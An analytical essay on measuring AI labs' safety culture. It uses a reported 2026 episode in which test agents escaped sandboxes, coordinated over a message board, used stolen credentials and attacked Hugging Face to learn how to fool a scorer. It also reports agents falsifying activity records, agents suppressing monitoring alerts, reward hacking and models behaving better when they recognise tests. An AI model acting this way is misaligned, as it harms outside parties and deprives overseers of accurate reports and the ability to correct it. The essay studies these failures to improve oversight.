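In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another.

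OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report published that August. The table places the events on the ladder. A dash means OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing at the time.

| Date | Event | Level | What staff noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with an impossible task tried to get past its network limits and failed | 3 | – |
| May 12–13 | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another | 2 | – |
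| May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission and used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users | 2 | Around this time, one team saw some message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to an internal software service | 2 | An alert on June 27; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4 | The agents' activity put the service out of action | 2 | An alert on July 5; staff repaired the service, and testing resumed on July 7 |
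| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | 2 | – |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 1 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 |

The first message between agents came 60 days before the attack. OpenAI reconstructed much of this history afterwards, so its staff did not have all the information in the table in June. But they had three warnings, one of which came two weeks before the attack and was about the same test.

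Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

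They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many believed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The investigation was independent but limited. OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential material, although the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents they studied would have done something worse in other circumstances.

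According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should ask the last two of these questions. They also matter for the ladder, because a count of breaches would treat two agents that commit the same harmless breach as equal, even if only one of them would have stopped at the first sign of damage.

### A security failure, a model failure or both

OpenAI (2026) filed its first announcement of the attack, on July 21, under "Security". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explained that it had initially seen the attack mainly as a security issue. It had since concluded that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies, ones at odds with their developers' intentions, to solve hard tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* also reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security.

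The incident resulted from both the model's behavior and the gaps in the sandbox. A model that kept to its task would not have attacked anyone through those gaps, and a properly sealed sandbox would have stopped the same agents from reaching Hugging Face, though they would presumably still have tried to get out.

The label affected how people responded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the messages meant, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. The leaders removed exposed credentials, closed a known route to administrator access and rebuilt the service. These were sensible repairs for a security fault, but they did not address the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and the agents found a new one a day after testing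 resumed. The operators at Texas City made a similar mistake with the pressure in their tower.

The attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. There were no reported deaths or injuries, so only the provision on deception could apply. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. But the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the researchers found no attempts to fool people. Lawyers could argue over whether that is deception against the developer. If the law does not clearly cover an attack by 700 agents on another company, a lab needs a much lower threshold for recording incidents internally.

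California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under state laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major lab had identified.

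These are allegations that no court had ruled on when the state filed. OpenAI's own account supports the allegation about missed warning signs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reached the same conclusion. The evidence on culture is weaker. The staff who let the test continue on June 27 may have been under pressure to finish it, or they may have thought that probing a network was roughly what agents should do in a hacking test. OpenAI's account does not show which.

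### Which measure would have given warning

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of it and counted unauthorized messages between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

This is the Texas City error within model safety. A manager who watched the overall rate would have been tracking the right hazard but missed the change, because mild cases were so much more common. If a run has 500 mild cases and 5 serious ones, the serious ones can triple while the total rises by only 2 percent. A lab should therefore report serious cases separately, even if the numbers are small.

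OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed the computer systems around them during training, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Training sometimes rewarded this probing. The rate of probing would have been a useful warning even if no one had sorted the cases by severity, but OpenAI measured it only in retrospect.

Tracking whether tests had been checked for impossible tasks might also have helped. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one [(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47]. Such checks are ordinary maintenance, and a lab could record them at level 4.

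Tests of the public product would have been falsely reassuring. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. But the model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so testing the product would have measured a different hazard.

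OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which AI systems read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but the company improved its detection with hindsight of this attack. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the test continued after OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack.

The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the new monitors. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on June 27. The rule also provides an easily checked indicator, the share of serious alerts that ended in a pause or a documented reason not to pause.

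### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The misconfiguration makes this a security failure. It was also a model failure if the models had reason to know that the organizations were real and outside the exercise. The simplest warning would have come at level 3, from testing before each evaluation whether it could reach the outside world.

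In late September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by Fortune. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Those tests measured the relevant conduct and apparently caught the model's failure before release. OpenAI's executives, unlike BP's, acted on the bad results. It is hard to say whether they would have done so without the public alarm that followed the July attack.

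According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted in the lawsuit that OpenAI had reported finding in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such interference deserves close attention even if it causes no damage, because the other counts depend on the monitors. A lab can test them by planting known violations and recording how many the monitors catch.

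The number of known incidents has grown quickly. Bonta's office counted at least 80 involving OpenAI, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, and Fortune counted over 100 across the major labs. Neither figure is a good guide to whether models are getting worse. On September 16, OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", which should raise the count even if its models' behavior doesn't change. A sudden drop might be more worrying than a rise because, as with small leaks at a refinery, it could mean that fewer incidents are being reported.

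### Refusal rates

Labs have long measured model safety by the share of harmful requests, such as asking how to make a weapon, that a model refuses. This measure is as convenient as the recordable injury rate, because a lab can run thousands of these tests in a day and training changes the score quickly.

A model that refuses all 3,000 requests in a test may still comply with similar requests occasionally. If its true failure rate were 0.1 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot comfortably rule out a rate that high. At that rate, if people sent the model a million such requests in a year, it would comply with about a thousand of them.

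People who want dangerous help also make requests unlike those in standard tests. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that its experts had found universal jailbreaks (techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests) in every system they had tested. But the effort required had risen considerably for some models. The hours experts need to get past a model's safeguards would be a better measure than its refusal rate, but a more expensive one.

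Refusal rates are even less informative about what agents do on their own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as an unauthorized way to complete an authorized task, so there was no harmful request for them to refuse. A lab that showed its board a record refusal rate that July would have been in much the same position as the Texas City managers with their "best ever" injury rate.

The measure is still useful, though, as with injury rates, a bad score is more informative than a good one. A model that suddenly starts answering harmful requests probably has a broken safeguard, and refusals stop some casual misuse.

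### Safety scores that measure something else

Other safety tests have a similar problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined many language models' scores on standard ability tests into one capability score per model, then compared it with the models' results on tests that researchers described as safety tests. Results on several of these, including some tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present its higher safety-test scores as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

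A more capable model can also do more damage if it acts outside its limits, so greater capability could raise both the safety score and the danger. The study found that some safety tests tracked capability only weakly, so those can still be useful, but labs have good reason to check how closely a test tracks capability before showing executives its score.

Those results are from older models and don't directly compare routine scores with severe failures. A later experiment comes closer to that comparison. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. It behaved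 well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

The experiment shows that a model can score well in conversation and still behave badly in agentic work. It does not show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers deliberately introduced the model to ways of cheating. Financiarul describes another Anthropic test with a similar result, in which a model rewarded for shortcuts became more likely to break rules in new simulations and attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

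Scoring rules can encourage such conduct, as BP's bonus formula encouraged attention to minor injuries. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how ExploitGym graded the agents. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thought this was probably one reason for the agents' behavior.

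Suppose a pass is worth 1 point, an admission of failure 0, and a detected attempt to cheat −*c*. If a cheat has probability *q* of going undetected, it earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*c* points on average. With no penalty, any chance of going undetected makes cheating score better on average than admitting failure. If that chance is 20 percent, the penalty has to exceed 0.25 points to make admitting failure the better choice.

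A grading rule matters most during training, when the scores shape the model, and a penalty for cheating could also teach the model to hide it better. Giving some credit for reporting that a task seems impossible might be safer. The lab could then compare these reports with its list of tasks that no model has ever solved, to see how often its agents report that a task seems impossible when they should.

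## Whether the refinery lesson carries over to AI labs

An AI lab can repeat a refinery's mistakes without needing the same remedy. The Baker Panel did expect its findings to apply beyond BP. "We intend it for a broader audience", the Panel wrote of its report, in a passage that Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices* quotes. In 2007 the Department of Energy told its own facilities that BP had been weak in areas important to their safety too. But those facilities also handle dangerous materials, so applying the lesson to a company that trains AI models is a much longer step. The argument for taking it has three premises and a conclusion:

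1. A lab's frequent, easily counted harms and its rare, severe ones have different causes and controls.
2. Good figures on the frequent harms reassure managers about the severe ones.
3. People can name and observe precursors of the severe harms.
4. Therefore, culture measures should target the severe hazard directly.

All three premises are weaker for a lab than for a refinery.

### Do the same habits govern every hazard?

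Injuries and catastrophic model behavior have different causes. Almost no measure that stops a technician from falling off a ladder also stops an agent from breaking out of its sandbox.

People who doubt the premise are usually thinking of habits rather than equipment. Researchers call organizations that run dangerous operations with very few disasters, such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control centers, high-reliability organizations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists some of their principles, including preoccupation with failure and reluctance to simplify, and turns them into rules for alignment research, such as adversarial testing and several layers of safety checks. The principles don't mention any particular hazard, so a lab where people report small faults and managers fix them might deal equally well with a broken stair, a stolen password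 and a deceptive model.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give this view more support in *Unsafe at any AUC*, where they find the same few organizational failings behind the loss of a space shuttle, a reactor accident and a bank failure. For example, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. If rushed work and suppressed bad news precede disasters in such different industries, the underlying problem looks general.

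This is weaker evidence than it seems. The cases are organizations that had disasters, and Kroll and colleagues say that the same preconditions exist widely in the technology sector, where most companies have had no disaster. A comparison between organizations also can't show that any one of them treats all its hazards alike. BP's managers at Texas City worried about seat belts while inspections became overdue, and the comparison of 1,086 chemical facilities found little sign that injury rates and chemical accidents are correlated.

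The software industry offers a closer test. Large internet companies keep their services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering, which includes drills, written reviews of failures and an "error budget", the amount of downtime a service is allowed. A service that must be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up those minutes, the company postpones launching new features. Executives can usually overrule this, but they must then provide a written review.

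Those habits would be desirable in a lab that trains dangerous models, and many labs probably have them already. But Kroll and colleagues point out that the error budget depends on leaders committing in advance to a reputation for reliability. Leaders can make that commitment fairly easily because outages lose the company money and customers, whereas a dangerous tendency in a model has no such effect until it does harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff repaired the service that agents had taken down but did not fix the agents' behavior.

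Good habits can therefore help with any hazard, but only if people at the company regard it as a kind of failure. The premise holds for injuries but only partly for information security, because some controls that stop thieves from taking a model's weights also stop an agent from copying them.

### What labs have instead of an injury rate

No AI lab is known to have cited its injury rate as proof that its models are safe, so the second premise is false if "frequent harms" means injuries. It could still be true if the phrase means harms measured by some other figure.

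Kroll and colleagues propose benchmarks as the AI counterpart to injury rates. A benchmark is a standard test of a model for qualities such as bias, toxicity or alignment. They argue that the industry equates good benchmark results with safety, although the results describe only the model and not the organization that runs it. Refusal rates are one example. Benchmarks are related to the hazard, unlike injury rates, which makes them better evidence but probably also more likely to mislead, because a board that would reject injury rates as evidence about biological weapons might accept "safety benchmarks".

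A good record in a different setting can also give false reassurance. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX airliner had already performed well on a military tanker. According to Kroll and colleagues, the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed. A lab would be making a similar argument if it cited a model's clean record as a chatbot to justify using it as an agent.

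Even a culture score could give false reassurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the safety policies that AI companies publish. It gave one company 75 percent for having "a strong risk culture" because the company's document explicitly mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. BP might have scored well by this measure in 2004, since it had a group-wide process safety standard, but that standard changed nothing at Texas City.

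There is much less evidence that such figures have changed a decision at an AI lab. A BP vice president said publicly that good figures kept executives from intervening, but nobody at an AI lab seems to have said the same. Kroll and colleagues claim that the industry confuses benchmarks with safety, but they mostly assert this rather than document it.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on whether the figure reassures people. A figure that gives little information about the severe hazard is a poor measure of it either way, and if it does reassure people, it is also harmful.

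### Can anyone name the precursors?

The claim about precursors is the hardest to apply to AI labs. Engineers understand how steel corrodes and can measure a pipe's thickness, and the pipe changes little from one year to the next. AI researchers understand far less about why models fail, and labs replace their models within months.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) considers estimating the risk numerically. The usual method is to break a threat into steps, give each step a probability and combine them. This is feasible for cyberattacks because security researchers have cataloged attackers' methods for decades. Loss of control has no established list of steps and no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate. Tests of a model's propensities (what it tends to do, not just what it can do) are still too immature to supply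 the numbers.

What testers learn may soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model and the software around it.

Unlike a corroding pipe, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 95 percent of tests as tests and never breaks its limits in those. Testers will see it break its limits in only 0.05 percent of tests, a twentieth of the true rate. If the next model recognizes 99 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.01 percent even if the model behaves no better in real use.

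Labs can reduce this problem by counting what agents do in ordinary work as well as in tests. They can also examine the barriers around the model, which people understand much better than the model itself. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control partly in terms of time, as a state in which people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt what an AI system changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. They question whether monitoring with a delay of 30 minutes is fast enough. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. Labs can measure the delay, and check which parts of the company's code the monitors leave out, without a theory of the agent's motives.

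Safety research also gives a more general reason to expect precursors. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. One lesson is that systems tend to drift toward higher risk, and that people can detect the drift with leading indicators. This fits Jens Rasmussen's earlier finding that safety defenses are likely to degenerate when pressure to cut costs dominates. The lesson should apply as much to a lab's alert reviews as to a refinery's inspections. It applies less obviously to the model, which can acquire a new ability in training even if nobody has neglected anything.

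So a lab can name many precursors among its barriers, but any list of precursors in the model's own behavior will be provisional. This is a reason to measure culture as well, because a lab with an incomplete list depends on someone noticing a problem that isn't on it and speaking up. Culture changes more slowly than software. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic, in-depth assessments for safety culture and governance, and continuous automated monitoring for whatever changes quickly.

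### Manheim's obstacles to a safety culture

A lab that chooses the right hazard to track may still struggle to build a culture around it. David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, described several obstacles in a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*.

A safety culture usually requires people to agree about the risks, and people in AI do not. Kroll and colleagues, for example, reject talk of existential risk from future AI and want AI safety to focus on harms happening now, especially to marginalized communities. One can accept their account of how organizations fail without accepting their choice of hazard. The staff of a single lab may be just as divided as the field. If a survey asks them only about "safety", some will answer about biased hiring software and others about human extinction.

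Another obstacle is that people pay more attention to dangers that could hurt them. At Texas City, the workers nearest the equipment knew it well and had reason to worry, because they would be the first to die in an accident. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. A lab therefore can't rely on fear to make its staff observant, and it is harder to tell whose survey answers deserve the most weight. The people who read agents' activity records every day may be the nearest equivalent to the refinery's operators.

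Manheim also notes that most safety cultures rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit familiar risks better than unprecedented ones. AI companies took many of their norms from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups, which value speed. Such norms are hard to change once established. He thought that AI companies, unlike airlines or nuclear operators, did not put safety ahead of profit and were not hiring people who cared about safety culture.

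Some of this is now out of date. Since the incidents of 2026, labs have had real failures to study and rehearse, so they no longer have to build their routines around imagined ones. A safety problem has also stopped at least one product, when OpenAI dropped a planned release that September. But most victims of a catastrophe would still be people outside the lab.

Manheim's remedies include looking for risks in advance, red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) and audits. He thinks audits are most useful once a company already cares about safety, because otherwise most safety measures turn into box-ticking. The same presumably applies to culture surveys, which can help managers who want to know what is wrong but probably won't make indifferent managers care.

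### Four views of what to measure

One can respond to these difficulties in at least four ways. Few writers on AI have directly addressed the choice among them, so the table marks which placements are inferred.

| What to measure | Who comes nearest | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Model behavior alone | Developers who rely on benchmarks, as Kroll and colleagues describe them | Inferred from what they do |
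| Each hazard separately | The Baker Panel; Brundage and colleagues | Inferred. The Panel surveyed process safety alone, and Brundage and colleagues separate risks in audits, not in culture scores |
| General safety culture | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*; researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite in favor of auditing developers' safety culture | Stated, though not as an argument against separate scores |
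| How the whole system is controlled | Leveson; Dobbe; Carlucci and colleagues; Kroll and colleagues | Stated, but their distrust of culture scores is mostly inferred |

Of the alternatives to separate scores, measuring model behavior alone is the least satisfactory. A lab's culture should improve how its models behave, but measuring that behavior does not show whether staff would report a fault or whether managers would act on the report. A general measure is easier to defend, but it assumes that a company treats all its hazards alike, which is doubtful. The most serious alternative is to examine control of the whole system.

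### Leveson's system safety view

Leveson thinks both measurement and culture matter. In *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2011), she told a Senate committee that she had served on the Baker Panel. Control Global's *Lessons from Texas City* (2007) summarizes her lessons from that work: injury rates are misleading, companies need to measure process safety effectively, and they must avoid a "culture of denial". Dobbe considers her lesson about blame and culture the most crucial of the seven.

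But her method starts with control. In her view, safety depends on how the parts of a system, including people, rules and regulators, affect one another, so an accident can happen even if every part works as designed. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, then identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Finally, they map who or what is supposed to keep the system out of those states.

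According to Dobbe, anyone responsible for such control needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate model of what they are controlling. An on-call manager at a lab would need a rule that agents stay in their sandbox, the authority to stop a test, alerts about what the agents are doing, and a correct idea of what the alerts mean. The operators at Texas City had a faulty level indicator and no training on overfilling, so they lacked good feedback and an accurate model.

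Carlucci and colleagues tried this approach on a generic frontier lab that lets an AI agent work on the company's own code. They reconstructed the lab's controls from public documents, mainly developers' safety frameworks and the law, and looked for gaps. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, but they did not name who maintains the access policy, assesses catastrophic risk, reports incidents, or can pause or restrict a model. They did name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but no one with the same authority to reduce it.

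These are gaps in published documents, and labs may have filled them internally. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after serious alerts partly fills one. A culture survey could easily miss such a gap, because employees might truthfully agree that their lab takes catastrophic risk seriously without knowing who can shut down a model overnight.

In a related objection, Kroll and colleagues warn that "culture is not an operating system", meaning managers can't install it and expect a predictable reduction in risk. A good culture lets a junior engineer challenge a launch, but the success of that challenge depends on whether the organization has already agreed to accept the consequences of stopping. Engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather made launching the space shuttle Challenger riskier, but NASA launched it anyway.

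Appointing an official critic may not help much either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or others took it for a formality.

This is a good objection to using culture scores alone, but culture and control are not really alternatives. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators identified the driver's conduct as the probable cause. As Dobbe recounts, they also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about drivers' tendency to become complacent. They attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. An assessor could have checked for each failing before the crash and learned something about the culture from the results.

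Leveson's approach also has limits. Kroll and colleagues favor it, but they say that an analysis is valid only within the boundary its analysts draw, and that people will more easily mistake passing an analysis for proof of safety when it is more detailed. Passing could then give false reassurance, as the "best ever" injury rate did. They also leave open whether the method's usefulness carries over to AI. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably find different hazards from the same documents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's method to classify the causes of losing control of an AI system, but does not compare it with other methods. The evidence therefore supports using the approach alongside others, not in place of them.

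### What the corrected premises support

Workplace injuries have little to do with catastrophic model behavior, though security overlaps with it. Routine model tests may falsely reassure labs, as low injury rates reassured BP, but the evidence for this is thin. Labs can observe failing barriers fairly well, but have more trouble observing warning signs in models.

These corrected premises still support asking staff about catastrophic model behavior by name and scoring those answers separately, but they don't justify measuring only that. A lab also needs direct evidence of who can stop a model and whether they do, because staff can't report on controls they have never seen. It should also keep some general questions about speaking up, since it can't list every precursor to a catastrophe in advance.

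Separate scores are also the safer choice if one is unsure whether a lab's safety culture is the same across hazards, because an average could hide one that the lab neglects. If the lab handles all its hazards equally well, the scores will be similar, and it will have asked a few unnecessary questions.

The measure should include workplace conditions when they can contribute to a severe accident. Fatigue played a role at Texas City. According to a timeline in the *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, Merritt, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, told the newly formed Baker Panel in November 2005 that cuts in the number of operators had also played a role. At Chernobyl, the plant delayed a safety test for many hours to keep supplying power to factories with quotas to meet, and the late shift then ran the test without recognizing the danger (Kroll and colleagues). For an AI lab, the equivalent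 conditions would be how many people test models and answer alerts, and how many hours they work.

Security measures belong with process safety when they act as barriers. Sandboxes and limits on access to model weights can stop an AI agent as well as a thief, so a weakness in either makes a catastrophe more likely. Phishing tests for staff who can't reach the models matter much less. The lab should still record ordinary injuries for its workers' sake, but it should not treat a low number as evidence that its models are safe.

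## A culture measure with a separate score for each hazard

Few people who assess AI labs question ordinary employees, and the assessors who look at safety culture tend not to say which hazard they mean. A lab that wants a separate score for catastrophic model behavior will have to write most of the questions itself.

### What current assessments ask

In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Most indicators concern what models can do, what harm they have caused and how companies plan to control them. None covers injuries to staff. The institute says it cannot assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

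The institute sent nine companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing, and five companies returned it. One question asks which concerns the company's whistleblowing policy covers, and the options include loss of control and breaches of the company's public safety framework. All three companies that answered it ticked both of these. These are suitable hazards to ask about, but the companies fill in the survey themselves, so the answers describe their policies and don't show whether employees trust them.

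The Index comes closer to measuring staff attitudes in its indicator on reporting culture. For best practice, the Future of Life Institute wants at least one anonymous survey in which 70 percent or more of staff agree, "I can raise safety concerns without fear", but none of the indicator's nine entries cites a staff survey. The statement doesn't specify a hazard, and the cases the institute collected for the indicator also cover different kinds of concern. They include a former Google Cloud director who said he suffered retaliation for reporting a supervisor's drunkenness, and an Alibaba employee dismissed after accusing her manager of sexual assault. Such cases are relevant because retaliation over one subject probably discourages people from raising others, but they are weak evidence about whether an engineer at the same company could delay a launch because of a worrying test result.

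The 70 percent threshold is also rather low. A lab could meet it with 30 percent of its staff disagreeing, which is above the Baker Panel's 25 percent threshold for negative answers.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that deals with systemic risks, has a better version. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Employees would answer for themselves, and the questions would be about large-scale harm from models.

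However, a company can follow the Code without running such a survey, since surveys are only one of seven examples. The chapter also applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. And because "systemic risks" covers several hazards, an employee who would readily report one but not another has no way to say so in the survey.

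Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to staff interviews, but they do not say in their summary which of their four risk categories the safety culture assessment should cover.

| Assessment | What it covers on staff attitudes or conduct | Hazard named | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, company survey | What the whistleblowing policy covers and whom it protects | Loss of control; breaches of the safety framework | The company |
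| AI Safety Index, reporting culture | Whether staff can raise "safety concerns" without fear; cases of retaliation | None | The institute, from public evidence |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Systemic risks, taken together | Staff |
| Brundage and colleagues | Staff interviews; periodic assessment of safety culture | Four categories for the whole audit, none for culture in particular | Staff and auditors |

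### One statement for three hazards

This example uses an invented lab and invented figures. The lab plans to ask staff whether they agree that "People here report problems even when it delays a launch". An employee could take "problems" to mean a trailing cable, a shared password or a model that helps people make weapons. The lab therefore writes three versions, one for each kind of problem, and 800 people answer all three.

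| Statement | Positive | Negative | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People here report injuries and unsafe working conditions even when it delays a launch | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| People here report weaknesses in the protection of our models against theft even when it delays a launch | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| People here report signs that a model could cause serious harm even when it delays a launch | 63% | 27% | 10% |
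| Average | 81% | 13% | 6% |

The average is above the Baker Panel's 80 percent line for positive answers and below its 20 percent line for negative ones, so a board that saw only the bottom row would have no reason to ask further questions. Yet 27 percent of respondents, or 216 people, do not believe that their colleagues would report a dangerous model if doing so delayed a launch, which is above the Panel's 25 percent line.

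The two scores are not entirely comparable, because a report about a model's behavior may well delay a launch, while a report of a broken chair hardly ever does. This makes the workplace statement easier to agree with. The 31-point gap therefore doesn't prove that staff care less about dangerous models, but it does show that they expect people to stay silent when the lab most needs a report.

All three statements are about what "people here" do because employees are likely to overrate their own courage. The drawback is that respondents need to have seen how their colleagues behave. The statement on models covers both a model that acts on its own and a model that helps a malicious user, and different teams may handle these two dangers. A lab with room for a fourth statement should separate them.

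A lab should avoid adding many more scores. The Baker Panel found that BP's head office had imposed so many well-intentioned initiatives on its refineries that the "initiative overload" may have undermined process safety. A lab could similarly overload its evaluators by sending them a long questionnaire in the week before a release.

### Whose answers to separate

The lab next divides the answers on model behavior by job.

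| Group | Respondents | Positive | Negative | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who train or evaluate models | 300 | 162 (54%) | 123 (41%) | 15 (5%) |
| Everyone else | 500 | 342 (68%) | 93 (19%) | 65 (13%) |
| All | 800 | 504 (63%) | 216 (27%) | 80 (10%) |

The people closest to the models are more than twice as likely to answer negatively. Chance does not plausibly explain a 22-point gap between groups of this size. The people closest to the models may have watched colleagues keep quiet about a bad result, while a recruiter or an accountant can judge only by what the company says about itself. They may also have higher standards for what counts as reporting a problem. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but either would be a reason to talk to them before the next launch.

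The company-wide figure also depends on the lab's mix of staff. Suppose the lab hires enough sales and office staff to double the second group to 1,000 respondents, and they answer in the same proportions as before. That group would then give 186 negative answers and the people who work on models would still give 123, for a total of 309 out of 1,300. The overall figure would fall from 27 to 24 percent, back under the Panel's line, without any change in existing employees' answers.

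The lab should still survey everyone, because a lawyer or a customer support agent sometimes notices what an engineer misses. But for each hazard it should decide in advance which group's answers will count most:

- for workplace safety, technicians in server halls and workshops, including contractors
- for information security, people who can reach the model weights and those who manage that access
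- for model behavior, people who train and evaluate models, and those who answer alerts about them

If the lab waits until it has the results, its managers may be tempted to choose whichever group gave the best answers. The lab should also report managers' answers separately, since they may be more positive than their teams' answers, as they were at Texas City.

Separate scores are harder to report for small teams. A lab might have only eight people testing for biological weapons risks, and they won't answer frankly if their director can work out who said what. The Baker Panel's minimum of 15 people per reported group is sensible, but a lab must also make sure that nobody can work out a smaller group's results by subtraction. If it publishes figures for a department of 40 and for 30 of its members, anyone can calculate the figures for the other 10.

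People who don't reply can also affect the result. Suppose 400 people train or evaluate models and 100 of them didn't answer the survey. The negative share would be 31 percent (123 of 400) if all 100 would have answered positively, and 56 percent if all 100 would have answered negatively. Even the lower figure is above the 25 percent line, so the lab can act on this result without chasing the missing replies.

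### What "don't know" means

Some companies drop the "don't know" answers and calculate percentages from the rest. Here that would raise both the positive share on model behavior, from 63 to 70 percent (504 of 720), and the negative share, from 27 to 30 percent (216 of 720). It would also raise the negative share among staff who don't work on models from 19 to 21 percent (93 of 435), past the Panel's 20 percent line. The lab should keep these answers in the total and report them in their own column, so that readers can see how much the results depend on them.

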